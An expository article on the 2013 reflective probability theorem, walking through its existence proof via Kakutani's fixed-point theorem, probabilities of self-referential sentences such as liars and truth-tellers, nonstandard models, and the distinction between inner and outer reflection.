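Suppose φ is equivalent to ¬ψ. Then φ ∧ ψ is a contradiction, so the new rule gives P(φ) = P(¬ψ ∧ φ). Applying the rule to ¬ψ, with φ as the other sentence, gives P(¬ψ) = P(¬ψ ∧ φ) + P(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), where the last term is 0 because ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ is also a contradiction. So P(φ) = P(¬ψ). This proves that two equivalent sentences have equal values if one begins with a negation sign. Any other equivalent pair also has equal values, because each sentence has the same value as its double negation, and the two double negations have equal values.

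The values must also lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise we could take two models M and N and let P(φ) be twice φ's truth value in M minus its truth value in N. This P satisfies all the earlier conditions, but it assigns 2 to a sentence that holds only in M and −1 to that sentence's negation.

The equivalence between such conditions and measures over models is older than the draft. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, includes equal values for equivalent sentences among the conditions and tentatively credits the theorem to Haim Gaifman. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, cite Gaifman (1964) for a version that refers to a theory Γ. In that version, P(φ) = 1 if Γ proves φ, P(φ) = 0 if Γ refutes φ, and P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true. These conditions imply that equivalent sentences have equal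 values. If Γ proves that φ and χ are equivalent, it also proves that exactly one of φ and ¬χ is true, so P(φ) + P(¬χ) = 1. Since P(χ) + P(¬χ) = 1 too, P(φ) = P(χ).

### Building a theory at random

It remains to prove that a P that meets the repaired conditions comes from a measure. The draft does this by using P to build a complete theory at random. List all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which is possible because the language is countable. Start with the empty set T₀. At step n, add φₙ with probability

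$$P(\varphi_n \mid T_{n-1}) = \frac{P(\varphi_n \wedge T_{n-1})}{P(T_{n-1})}$$

and add ¬φₙ otherwise. Here a finite set of sentences stands for their conjunction, and P(T₀) counts as 1.

For example, let P(φ₁) = 0.6, P(φ₂) = 0.5 and P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = 0.2. The process adds φ₁ with probability 0.6. If it does, it then adds φ₂ with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. If it adds ¬φ₁ instead, it then adds φ₂ with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4. Overall it adds φ₂ with probability 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5, which is P(φ₂).

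In general, the random theory contains each sentence φ with probability P(φ). The process never makes a choice that has probability 0, so each Tₙ has positive probability and is therefore consistent. By the compactness theorem, the union of all the Tₙ is also consistent, and it is complete because each sentence or its negation was added at some step. The probability of reaching a particular Tₙ is a product of n fractions in which each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving P(Tₙ). By the addition rule, summing this over all possible Tₙ that contain φₙ gives P(φₙ).

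The draft reaches the same conclusion with a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. As the process runs, P(φ | Tₙ) is a martingale that starts at P(φ) and eventually settles at 0 or 1. So8res was not sure why this settling should matter. It matters because the average of a quantity that ends up at 0 or 1 is the chance that it ends up at 1, which here is the chance that the finished theory contains φ. Since the average never changes, that chance is P(φ).

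No weight is lost in the limit, even though the process makes infinitely many choices. Suppose that we add sentences to a list one by one and that the conjunction of the list always has probability at least some fixed ε > 0. Each conjunction is then consistent, so by compactness some complete theory contains all the sentences on the list. Benja Fallenstein pointed out that this is what one needs to extend a finitely additive probability to a countably additive measure.

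Strictly speaking, this is a measure over complete consistent theories, and a language has too many models for them all to form a set. But every consistent theory has a model, so we can pick one for each theory and transfer the measure to the chosen models.

### The set of candidates

Let A be the set of coherent distributions over L′ that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. Each P in A is a point with one coordinate for every sentence of L′, and a sequence $P_n$ converges to P if $P_n(\varphi) \to P(\varphi)$ for each sentence φ separately. Fallenstein showed that this agrees with the standard notion of convergence for probability measures on the space of complete theories.

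*A is nonempty.* T is consistent, so it has a model. Pr does not appear in T, so we can give Pr any interpretation in that model. The distribution that puts all its weight on the resulting model is in A.

*A is convex.* A mixture of two coherent distributions, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, is coherent because it comes from the same mixture of their measures. If both give an axiom probability 1, so does the mixture.

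This confused a commenter, who took A to be the set of distributions that satisfy outer reflection. He was right that there is no reason to think that set is convex, and in fact it is convex only if it has at most one member. Suppose $P_1$ and $P_2$ both satisfy outer reflection, with $P_1(\varphi) = 0.3$ and $P_2(\varphi) = 0.7$. Both give "0.4 < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 0.6" probability 0, so an equal mixture of them does too. But the mixture gives φ probability 0.5, so outer reflection requires it to give that statement probability 1. The same problem arises for any two such distributions that disagree about some sentence. So the proof has to start from a larger set and show that it contains a reflectively consistent distribution.

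*A is compact.* Given any sequence of distributions in A, we can choose a subsequence whose values on φ₁ converge, then a subsequence of that whose values on φ₂ converge, and so on. Taking the first member of the first subsequence, a later member of the second, a still later member of the third, and so on gives a subsequence that converges on every sentence. Its limit is in A because each condition for membership is a weak inequality or an equation involving at most three values of P, and limits preserve these.

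### Distributions that describe P

For each P in A, let $R_P$ be the set of all true open-interval statements about P:

$$R_P = \{\, a < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b \;:\; \varphi \text{ in } L',\; a, b \text{ rational},\; a < P(\varphi) < b \,\}$$

Let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in $R_P$. Then P satisfies outer reflection exactly when P belongs to f(P).

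To apply Kakutani's theorem, we need f(P) to be nonempty for every P in A, including the many P that describe themselves badly. We prove this by compactness, because P(φ) may be irrational and a model of T may contain no irrational numbers, in which case we cannot simply interpret Pr as P. Any finite part of $R_P$ mentions finitely many sentences, and for each such sentence φ it requires the value of Pr to lie in finitely many open intervals that all contain P(φ). The intersection of these intervals is an open interval, so it contains a rational number. We can therefore take a model of T, give Pr a suitable rational value for each sentence mentioned, and give it the value 0 everywhere else. The resulting model satisfies T and this finite part of $R_P$. By compactness, some model satisfies T and all of $R_P$, and the distribution Q with all its weight on that model belongs to f(P).

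Such a Q takes only the values 0 and 1. If P(φ) = 0.3, Q gives probability 1 to the statements that place Pr(⌜φ⌝) arbitrarily close to 0.3, although Q(φ) is 0 or 1. The statements about Pr that have probability 1 under Q are therefore true of P but usually not all true of Q. This is allowed because nothing in T connects the truth of φ in a model with the value of Pr(⌜φ⌝) there.

f(P) is also convex. If two distributions give a sentence probability 1, so does any mixture of them.

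### Why the intervals have to be open

The remaining hypothesis is that f has a closed graph. Suppose that $P_n \to P$ and $Q_n \to Q$, and that $Q_n$ is in $f(P_n)$ for every n. We must show that Q is in f(P), meaning that Q gives probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P.

Suppose a < P(φ) < b. Because $P_n(\varphi)$ converges to P(φ), $a < P_n(\varphi) < b$ for all large enough n. For those n, $Q_n$ gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b". Since $Q_n$'s probability for this sentence converges to Q's, Q also gives it probability 1.

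With closed intervals, the graph is not closed. Suppose P(φ) = 0.3 and $P_n(\varphi)$ = 0.3 + 1/n. The closed version requires Q to give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ 0.3". But $P_n(\varphi)$ is above 0.3 for every n, so each $Q_n$ gives that sentence probability 0, and so does their limit Q.

Every earlier step also works for closed intervals. A is the same set, and the compactness argument still finds a model, because the overlap of finitely many closed intervals around P(φ) also contains a rational number. The liar sentence refutes the closed version, so the proof must fail at this step. In the one-dimensional picture, closed intervals make F(0.3) equal to {0}, because a Q that gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) = 0.3" gives G probability 0. The graph of F then loses its vertical piece and no longer meets the diagonal, so F has no fixed point.

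### The fixed point

Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, and A has one for every sentence. A commenter on the draft pointed out that the proof needed the extension to infinite-dimensional spaces, which Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published in 1952. The extension has the same hypotheses, provided that the surrounding space meets some mild conditions, which the space of all functions from sentences to real numbers does. The commenter also noticed that checking closedness with sequences, as in the last step, is not valid in every infinite-dimensional space, but it is valid here because L′ has only countably many sentences.

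So some P in A belongs to f(P). This P is coherent and gives probability 1 to T and to every true open-interval statement about itself, which completes the proof.

The argument proves that P exists, but it doesn't give a way to find P or show that there is only one. No algorithm could compute P, since it would have to separate the theorems of T from the sentences that T refutes. One reader who worked through the proof concluded that it does not depend on the axiom of choice, which mathematicians often associate with existence proofs of this type.

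### Axioms that contain Pr

The theorem requires T's axioms to be in L, without the symbol Pr. This is more restrictive than it looks, because theories like PA and ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice added) include axiom *schemes*, which have one axiom for each formula of the language. In PA's induction scheme, the axiom for a formula F is that if F holds of 0, and holds of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. If the scheme covers only formulas of L, there is no induction for formulas about probabilities. P might then give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ₀⌝) > 1/2" and to "for every n, if Pr(⌜φₙ⌝) > 1/2 then Pr(⌜φₙ₊₁⌝) > 1/2", but probability less than 1 to "for every n, Pr(⌜φₙ⌝) > 1/2". Similarly, given a set of sentences, ZFC's comprehension scheme would not guarantee that the subset of those with probability above 1/2 exists.

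Fallenstein noticed this in the comments on the draft and proposed letting T contain Pr, provided that T is consistent with $R_P$ for every coherent P. The proof uses the assumption that T is in L only to show that A and f(P) are nonempty, and the new condition is enough for both. Fallenstein first suggested requiring only that T be consistent with each open-interval statement alone, but withdrew the suggestion. That condition is too weak because an axiom of the form "these two statements are not both true" can be consistent with each statement but not with both together.

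If ZFC is consistent, it still satisfies the condition when Pr can occur in its schemes. Fallenstein argued for this by taking a standard model of ZFC and interpreting Pr as P. For the schemes to hold there, P should be a set in the model, and the existence of a model that contains every such function is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC. The compactness argument from the previous steps avoids this assumption. For a finite part of $R_P$, we interpreted Pr as a function that has certain rational values on finitely many codes and is 0 elsewhere. A formula of L can define this function, so every formula that contains Pr is equivalent, in that model, to one that doesn't, and the schemes hold for it as well. The same argument works for PA, so the theorem holds for either theory with Pr in its schemes, as long as the original theory is consistent.

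Christiano agreed that Fallenstein's repair looked as though it would work, although he had no time just then to put it into the paper.

### The hoped-for set theory

Some axioms about Pr do not meet Fallenstein's condition, and Christiano's example of one came from a more ambitious project. Naive set theory has an unrestricted comprehension principle, by which every condition φ(x) has a set S of exactly the things that satisfy it. Bertrand Russell refuted it in 1901 with the condition "x is not a member of itself", since the corresponding set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. The announcement of the 2013 result mentioned hopes for a probabilistic replacement: for every φ there is a set S such that

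$$P(x \in S) = P(\varphi(x)).$$

For Russell's condition, this gives P(S ∈ S) = P(S ∉ S). The two probabilities sum to 1, so each is 1/2. This avoids the paradox in much the same way as for the probabilistic liar.

The theorem does not prove this. Suppose we add to T the axiom that Pr(⌜S ∈ S⌝) = Pr(⌜S ∉ S⌝), and take a coherent P with P(S ∈ S) = 0.7. $R_P$ then contains statements that imply Pr(⌜S ∈ S⌝) > 0.6 and Pr(⌜S ∉ S⌝) < 0.4, which together contradict the axiom. So f(P) is empty, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. A proof would have to start from a smaller set of candidates that already satisfy the axiom for every φ, and then show that each has a correct description within that set. Christiano thought this was possible but couldn't see how to fit the extra work into the paper. MIRI announced a further paper on the application to set theory, but Yudkowsky warned that the idea was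 at a very early stage and "could easily not work out at all".

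## Working out the probabilities of self-referential sentences

Kakutani's theorem proves that a reflectively consistent P exists but gives none of its values. For many self-referential sentences, though, checking cases with outer reflection either fixes the probability or narrows it to two or three values. Throughout, P is reflectively consistent and gives probability 1 to a base theory T that contains arithmetic.

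### Sentences about their own probability

The liar sentence G with p = 0.3 gets probability 0.3. Yudkowsky explained this by imagining a person who answers as P does. If we ask her whether her probability for G is above 0.2999, and whether it is below 0.30001, she gives a definite yes to both. She is unsure only about 0.3 itself, and thinks there is a 30% chance that her probability is a tiny bit below it. A commenter's friend suggested picturing the answer as a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike, around 30%. This picture works if 30% of the spike's weight lies to the left of 0.3.

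The same reasoning works for other conditions. Suppose W is equivalent to some condition on Pr(⌜W⌝), and let x = P(W). If the condition holds for every value near x, outer reflection gives it probability 1, so x = 1. If it fails for every value near x, then x = 0. Otherwise x is a boundary point of the condition, meaning the condition holds for some values arbitrarily close to x and fails for others. Reflection then doesn't determine the condition's probability, which can equal x.

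So the candidates are the boundary points, together with 0 if the condition fails near 0, and 1 if it holds near 1.

| W is equivalent to | Near 0 | Near 1 | Possible values of P(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.3 | Holds | Fails | 0.3 |
| Pr(⌜W⌝)² < 1/2 | Holds | Fails | √½ ≈ 0.707 |
| 0.2 < Pr(⌜W⌝) < 0.6 | Fails | Fails | 0, 0.2 or 0.6 |
| Pr(⌜W⌝) = 1/2 | Fails | Fails | 0 or 1/2 |
| Pr(⌜W⌝) ≠ 1/2 | Holds | Holds | 1/2 or 1 |

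Every reflectively consistent P has some irrational values, because the sentence in the row with the square can only have probability √½.

### Sentences about each other

Let A be equivalent to "Pr(⌜B⌝) < 1/2" and B to "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 1/2". If both were simply true or false, A would amount to "B is false" and B to "A is true", which is a liar paradox spread over two sentences. To find their probabilities, we go through the values of P(B):

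- **If P(B) < 1/2**, then "Pr(⌜B⌝) < 1/2" has probability 1, so P(A) = 1. Then "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 1/2" has probability 1, so P(B) = 1, a contradiction.
- **If P(B) > 1/2**, then P(A) = 0, so "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 1/2" has probability 0 and P(B) = 0, a contradiction.
- **If P(B) = 1/2**, then "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 1/2" must have probability 1/2. Any value of P(A) other than 1/2 would make that probability 0 or 1, so P(A) = 1/2.

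Both sentences therefore have probability 1/2. If A is instead "Pr(⌜B⌝) < 0.2" and B is "Pr(⌜A⌝) > 0.9", the same argument gives each sentence the threshold that appears in the other, so P(B) = 0.2 and P(A) = 0.9.

The argument does not fix the probability that A and B are both true. In a model, Pr(⌜A⌝) and Pr(⌜B⌝) can each be slightly above or below 1/2, in any combination, so P(A ∧ B) can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

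Longer loops work the same way. Any number of sentences can form a circle in which each is equivalent to the claim that the next one's probability is above 1/2, or to the claim that it is below 1/2. If one of them has a probability other than 1/2, the sentence before it has probability 0 or 1, and so on around the circle. This gives an ordinary assignment of true and false, which is possible only if the number of "below" sentences is even. If the number is odd, every sentence in the circle has probability 1/2.

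### Truth-tellers

A truth-teller is a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true. The probabilistic version is a sentence V equivalent to "Pr(⌜V⌝) > 1/2". This condition is false if V's probability is below 1/2 and true if it is above 1/2, so the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1.

In the one-dimensional picture from the existence proof, the graph for V runs along the bottom of the square to 1/2, rises vertically to the top, and then runs along the top to 1. It meets the diagonal three times, while the liar's graph meets it once.

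Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, found that reflection rules out every value except 0, the threshold and 1, but could not narrow the choice further. Coherence and outer reflection alone cannot narrow it, because all three values occur. To show this, we can rerun the existence proof using only the coherent distributions that give T probability 1 and V a chosen value v. This set is still nonempty, convex and compact. We have to check that for each P in the set, some Q in the set gives probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P.

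- **If v = 1**, those statements include "Pr(⌜V⌝) > 1/2" together with an upper bound. Any Q that gives them probability 1 also gives V probability 1, so Q is in the set.
- **If v = 0**, the same argument gives V probability 0.
- **If v = 1/2**, the statements are compatible with Pr(⌜V⌝) being slightly above 1/2 and with its being slightly below. A Q that puts half its weight on a model of each kind gives V probability 1/2.

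In each case Kakutani's theorem then provides a reflectively consistent P with P(V) = v.

There are uncountably many reflectively consistent distributions. Take one truth-teller for each of the thresholds 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. We can set the probability of each to 0 or 1 independently of the others, and by the same argument some reflectively consistent P has all the chosen values. The set of reflectively consistent distributions is therefore not convex.

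Maurmann found this unsatisfying because ordinary logic gives a definite answer in a similar case. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. A sentence equivalent to its own provability in PA meets this condition, so PA proves it. He had hoped to settle the probabilistic truth-tellers with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

### Curry's paradox with a threshold

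One way to prove Löb's theorem is to formalise the reasoning in Curry's paradox, with provability in place of truth. For the probabilistic counterpart of the Curry sentence, let A be any sentence, and let C be equivalent to "if Pr(⌜C⌝) > 1/2, then A". C has a definite probability.

- **If P(C) < 1/2**, the "if" part has probability 0. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so P(C) = 1, a contradiction.
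- **If P(C) > 1/2**, the "if" part has probability 1, so C and A hold in the same models apart from a set of weight 0, and P(C) = P(A).
- **If P(C) = 1/2**, then P(A) is at most 1/2, because A implies C.

So P(C) is the larger of 1/2 and P(A). If A is "0=1", C has probability 1/2, and if A has probability 0.8, so does C. The classical Curry sentence can be used to prove any A, but this C puts no constraint on A.

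Maurmann followed the classical derivation to see where it stops. His sentence L is equivalent to "if Pr(⌜L⌝) > 0, then Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", where θ is any sentence. Suppose P(L) > 0. By outer reflection, "Pr(⌜L⌝) > 0" has probability 1, so its conjunction with L has positive probability. The conjunction implies "Pr(⌜θ⌝) = 1", which therefore also has positive probability. By the converse of outer reflection, P(θ) = 1. So if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1, which is the conditional in L with P in place of Pr.

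The classical argument would now assert L itself and derive θ. That step fails here because outer reflection takes us from a fact about P to a sentence with probability 1 only if the fact would survive any small enough change in the values of P. The fact needed here is that P(L) = 0 or P(θ) = 1, and an arbitrarily small change can make it false. If P(θ) < 1, then P(L) = 0, even though what L states about Pr is true of P.

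Maurmann tried to repair the argument by loosening the thresholds. Every version failed, because one step needs a strict inequality in the condition on L and another needs a weak one. Replacing "at least a" with "above a − ε" loses only a little precision, but even that breaks the argument. The same imprecision that leaves the truth-tellers undecided also keeps us from using the Curry sentence to prove that everything has probability 1.

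### Certain to be below 1, and above every smaller number

The sentence H is equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", and P(H) = 1. Since 1 is greater than 1 − 1/n for every n, outer reflection gives probability 1 to each of the sentences

$$\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner) > \tfrac12,\quad \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner) > \tfrac23,\quad \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner) > \tfrac34,\ \ldots$$

P also gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", because that is equivalent to H. T proves that for any number r below 1 there is a positive n with r ≤ 1 − 1/n. By coherence, P gives probability 1 to "for some positive n, Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n", but probability 0 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" for each particular n.

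The sentences with probability 1 form a theory that contains T and all the true open-interval statements about P. This theory is consistent because P is coherent, but it is ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property it proves that a natural number has the property and also proves, for each n, that n does not.

T and the open-interval statements are together ω-consistent if T is a theory like PA, whose axioms are true in ℕ, because the open-interval statements are all true in ℕ when Pr is interpreted as P. (If P has irrational values, Pr has to be a relation instead of a function, as explained below.) The ω-inconsistency comes from adding H, which has probability 1 but does not follow from T and these statements. H is false when Pr is interpreted as P, because P(H) is not below 1. So P gives total weight 0 to the models in which Pr is an exact copy of P.

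tickli, the commenter who had noticed the slip in the draft's main theorem, used a mirror image of H. Let Z be equivalent to "Pr(⌜Z⌝) = 0". If P(Z) were above 1/n for some n, then "Pr(⌜Z⌝) > 1/n" would have probability 1 and Z would have probability 0. So P(Z) = 0. It follows that P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜Z⌝) ≠ 0" and, for every n, to "Pr(⌜Z⌝) < 1/n". tickli concluded that the theorem produces only nonstandard models, and Christiano agreed.

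The reasoning for G also applies to H. In a set of models with total weight 1, H and every sentence "Pr(⌜H⌝) > 1 − 1/n" hold, so 1 − Pr(⌜H⌝) is infinitesimal and these models are nonstandard. The argument for G covered only the models where Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, but for H it covers all models except a set of weight 0.

In ℕ, a function with rational values cannot come infinitesimally close to √½, because the only fractions there are ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits its main result to Fallenstein, removes this obstacle to standard models by replacing the function symbol with a relation between a sentence and two rationals, "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies strictly between a and b". In a standard model, this relation can describe any function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1. Even so, if T extends PA, every coherent P that satisfies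 outer reflection gives standard models total weight 0. H is again the reason, because a function that gives H a value above 1 − 1/n for every n gives it the value 1, which makes H false.

### Standard models without countable additivity

The last step of that proof concludes that infinitely many conditions, each with probability 1, hold together with probability 1. This requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability of the union of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. The same post shows that one can keep standard models by requiring additivity only for finitely many sets at a time.

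Let T₀ be the set of all sentences, including those with Pr, that hold in every standard model, where a standard model may interpret Pr as any function. T₀ is therefore consistent with a correct description of any coherent distribution. This meets Fallenstein's condition for axioms that contain Pr, so there is a reflectively consistent P that gives every sentence in T₀ probability 1. We can then define the weight of the set of standard models in which φ holds to be P(φ). If two sentences hold in the same standard models, T₀ proves that they are equivalent, so P gives them the same probability and the weight is well defined. The weights are also finitely additive.

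A sequence of standard models in which Pr(⌜H⌝) is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on shows how this avoids the contradiction. H is true in all of them, and for any given n, "Pr(⌜H⌝) > 1 − 1/n" fails in only finitely many. A weighting can give each model weight 0 and the whole sequence weight 1, just as a lottery with one ticket for every natural number can give each ticket probability 0 although some ticket wins. H and each sentence "Pr(⌜H⌝) > 1 − 1/n" then have weight 1, even though none of these models satisfies all of them.

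This is a cheap way to get standard models, because it changes none of the values P(φ). P still gives probability 1 to "for some n, Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n" and 0 to every instance. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects to this feature of the 2013 construction. She compares it with the Gaifman condition, which requires that

$$P(\exists x\,\varphi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P(\varphi(0)\vee\varphi(1)\vee\cdots\vee\varphi(n)).$$

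If φ(n) is "Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/(n+1)", the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, the largest possible gap. Exact theories of truth have a similar problem. The classical truth theory FS is ω-inconsistent, and so is arithmetic with a truth predicate in Łukasiewicz logic. For the Łukasiewicz case, *Infinitesimally False* proposes adding infinitesimal truth values.

### P as the standard part of Pr

Nonstandard analysis is a way of doing calculus with infinitesimals. Its standard part operation, st, takes a nonstandard number to the real number infinitesimally close to it. For example, if δ is infinitesimal, st(0.3 − δ) = 0.3. Numbers larger than every real number have no standard part.

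Fallenstein proposed reading P as the standard part of Pr:

$$P(\varphi) = \mathrm{st}(\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)).$$

In a set of models with total probability 1, the standard part of Pr(⌜φ⌝) equals P(φ) for every sentence φ at once. This is because outer reflection gives probability 1 to each statement that places Pr(⌜φ⌝) in an open interval around P(φ), and there are only countably many such statements. The standard part always exists because P gives probability 1 to "−1 < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 2".

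So Pr has the same standard parts in nearly all the models, and only the infinitesimals differ. In some models, Pr(⌜G⌝) is 0.3 − δ and G is true. In others, it is 0.3 or 0.3 + δ and G is false. Every intermediate probability of a liar sentence comes from these infinitesimal differences.

On Fallenstein's reading, one of these nonstandard models is the true one and describes the real world. To explain how that could be, he imagined an agent that computes an endless sequence of approximations P₁, P₂, P₃, … to its final probabilities. Infinitely many copies of a standard model can be combined into a single model called an ultrapower, whose elements are infinite sequences. A sentence holds in the ultrapower if it holds in "most" of the copies, where "most" is defined by an ultrafilter. For every way of dividing the copies into two groups, the ultrafilter counts one group as the majority, consistently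 and without ever picking a finite group. If the i-th copy interprets Pr as Pᵢ, the ultrapower's Pr represents the whole sequence.

For example, suppose the approximations give H the values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, .... Each value is below 1, so Pr(⌜H⌝) is below 1 in the ultrapower. For any n, all but finitely many of the values are above 1 − 1/n, so Pr(⌜H⌝) is too. Its standard part is therefore 1, the limit of the approximations. On this reading, "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1" describes the agent's calculation, which never reaches 1, and P(H) = 1 describes the limit. Fallenstein called the idea rather handwavy and did not know whether making it precise would be useful. The construction also depends on an ultrafilter that nobody can write down.

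### Splitting any sentence in two

Being nonstandard in this sense alone might still allow P to put all its weight on one or a few nonstandard models. Christiano guessed that no model could have positive probability, and tickli sketched a proof.

Let φ be any sentence with positive probability q, and let p be a rational between 0 and q. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ Pr(⌜φ ∧ S⌝) < p. Let x = P(φ ∧ S).

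- **If x < p**, then "Pr(⌜φ ∧ S⌝) < p" has probability 1, and so does S. Then x = P(φ) = q, which is not below p.
- **If x > p**, then S has probability 0, and so x = 0, which is not above p.

So x = p. S splits φ into two parts, φ ∧ S with probability p and φ ∧ ¬S with probability q − p, and we can choose p as we like. The liar sentence G is the case in which φ is a tautology. (tickli's sentence differs slightly, and his p lies between q/3 and 2q/3, which is enough for the proof.)

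The sentence 0=0 has probability 1 and can be split into two sentences of probability 1/2, those into four of probability 1/4, and so on. The splits can be exactly even because the probabilities are all rational. A complete theory contains exactly one sentence from each round, so its probability can't exceed that sentence's. After seven rounds each sentence has probability 1/128, so no complete theory can have probability 0.01, and further rounds rule out any smaller positive probability. Every complete theory therefore has probability 0, and so does every model, since a model can't have a higher probability than its theory.

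So a reflectively consistent P can't coincide with truth in a single model. It can't even be a weighted average of truth in countably many models, since each model would have weight 0 and the weights would sum to 0 instead of 1.

The splitting argument also gives an unlimited number of sentences that behave like independent fair coin tosses. Let S₁ have probability 1/2, let S₂ split S₁ into halves, and let S₃ split ¬S₁ into halves. The sentence (S₁ ∧ S₂) ∨ (¬S₁ ∧ S₃) has probability 1/2 whether or not S₁ holds, so it behaves like a second coin toss independent of the first. T can't decide S₁, because P gives probability 1 to everything T proves and 0 to everything T refutes.

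### Does the infinitesimal error matter?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if one reads Pr as P, H is false but has probability 1. Christiano replied that one should not expect P to behave well on exact statements, since it can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount. He had earlier compared this limitation to inexact floating-point comparisons.

The comparison is fair for statements about a fixed precision. If P(φ) is not exactly at the threshold, P assigns probability 1 to the correct answer about whether Pr(⌜φ⌝) is above it. Programmers often check whether two floating-point numbers differ by less than some tolerance instead of checking whether they are equal, and one can do the same with Pr. But a tolerance only moves the cut-off. If a rule accepts every sentence whose probability is above 0.89 instead of 0.9, a sentence E equivalent to "Pr(⌜E⌝) ≤ 0.89"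 has probability 0.89, and P doesn't settle whether the rule accepts E. This matters more when accepting such a sentence has very different consequences from rejecting it.

The error need not affect ordinary mathematics either. T only has to be consistent, so it can be the set of *all* arithmetical sentences true in ℕ. P then gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. Its models are still nonstandard, but every sentence without Pr has the same truth value in them as in ℕ.

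The comparison with floating-point numbers fails for sentences that quantify over all levels of precision. P gives probability 1 to "for some n, Pr(⌜H⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n", but for each particular number it also gives probability 1 to the claim that this number is not such an n. Someone who accepted the first sentence and checked 1, 2, 3 and so on would therefore search forever. A floating-point error always has a definite size, so a more precise calculation can reveal it. The difference between Pr(⌜H⌝) and 1 is smaller than any error a calculation could reveal, but P still gives probability 1 to a false claim that a whole number with this property exists.

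A better proof of the 2013 theorem would not satisfy critics who ask for standard models, because the result about standard models applies to every coherent P that satisfies outer reflection, however one constructs it. To have countable additivity, one must change the reflection principle or give up the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. Campbell-Moore does the second in her own construction, where a sentence like the liar may have only a range of possible probabilities. Her models use the standard natural numbers and can satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition suited to such ranges.

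## What the distribution cannot believe about its own accuracy

A reflectively consistent P describes itself correctly to within any positive margin, but it doesn't follow that P gives high probability to the claim that it does so. Similarly, a person's probabilities can be accurate even if she doubts that they are.

Outer reflection concerns accuracy. It is a fact about the function P, stated from outside the language. The second question concerns a sentence of L′, which we can call IR:

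$$\text{for all } \varphi, a, b:\ \text{ if } a < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b, \text{ then } \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner a < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\urcorner) = 1.$$

This is inner reflection. It is easy to confuse with outer reflection, partly because Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses P for both the function and the symbol, distinguished only by quotation marks.

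### Armstrong's second worry

The sentence H, equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", has probability 1, because outer reflection rules out any lower value. Armstrong pointed out that H is false when Pr is read as P, and also suspected that the system could itself carry out the reflection argument and prove "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1". That would refute H, so the negation of H would be a theorem with probability 0.

Christiano replied that we can prove P(H) = 1 but the system can't. The proof uses outer reflection as a general law. P gives probability 1 to each instance of this law, such as "0.29 < Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.31" for the liar with threshold 0.3, but gives probability 0 to the law itself, even though the law is true of P.

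Fallenstein added that the 2013 paper doesn't really contain a proof system, only a function from sentences to numbers. The nearest thing to one is the theory consisting of T and all the true open-interval statements about P. Armstrong's argument needs this theory to prove

$$\text{if } -1 < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner) < 1, \text{ then } \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner -1 < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner) < 1\urcorner) = 1.$$

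If it did, and if it also proved that Pr gives equivalent sentences the same value, it would prove "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1" and refute H. But P gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves, and P(H) = 1. So Armstrong's argument shows that the theory does not prove both. Armstrong then asked whether the interval statements alone might cause a contradiction. They can't, because a coherent P gives all of them probability 1 together with T.

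Christiano did not explain in this exchange why the general law gets probability 0, but the liar with "≤" gives a quick proof. Let N be equivalent to "Pr(⌜N⌝) ≤ p", so that P(N) = p, and let s be the sentence "p < Pr(⌜N⌝) < 2". Apart from models with total weight 0, s holds exactly where N fails, so P(s) = 1 − p. IR implies the conditional "if s, then Pr(⌜s⌝) = 1". Since P(s) is below 1, outer reflection gives "Pr(⌜s⌝) = 1" probability 0, so the conditional has the same probability as "not s", which is p. Therefore P(IR) is at most p. We can choose p as small as we like, so P(IR) = 0.

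A principle can therefore be true of a probability function and still lead to a contradiction when added as an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* makes a similar distinction. It derives a contradiction from an added axiom about certainty, but this does not rule out models of the original theory in which that principle is true. The last step of the derivation applies the rule that every theorem has probability 1 to a sentence proved with the principle's help. If the principle is true but not an axiom, the rule does not apply to that sentence.

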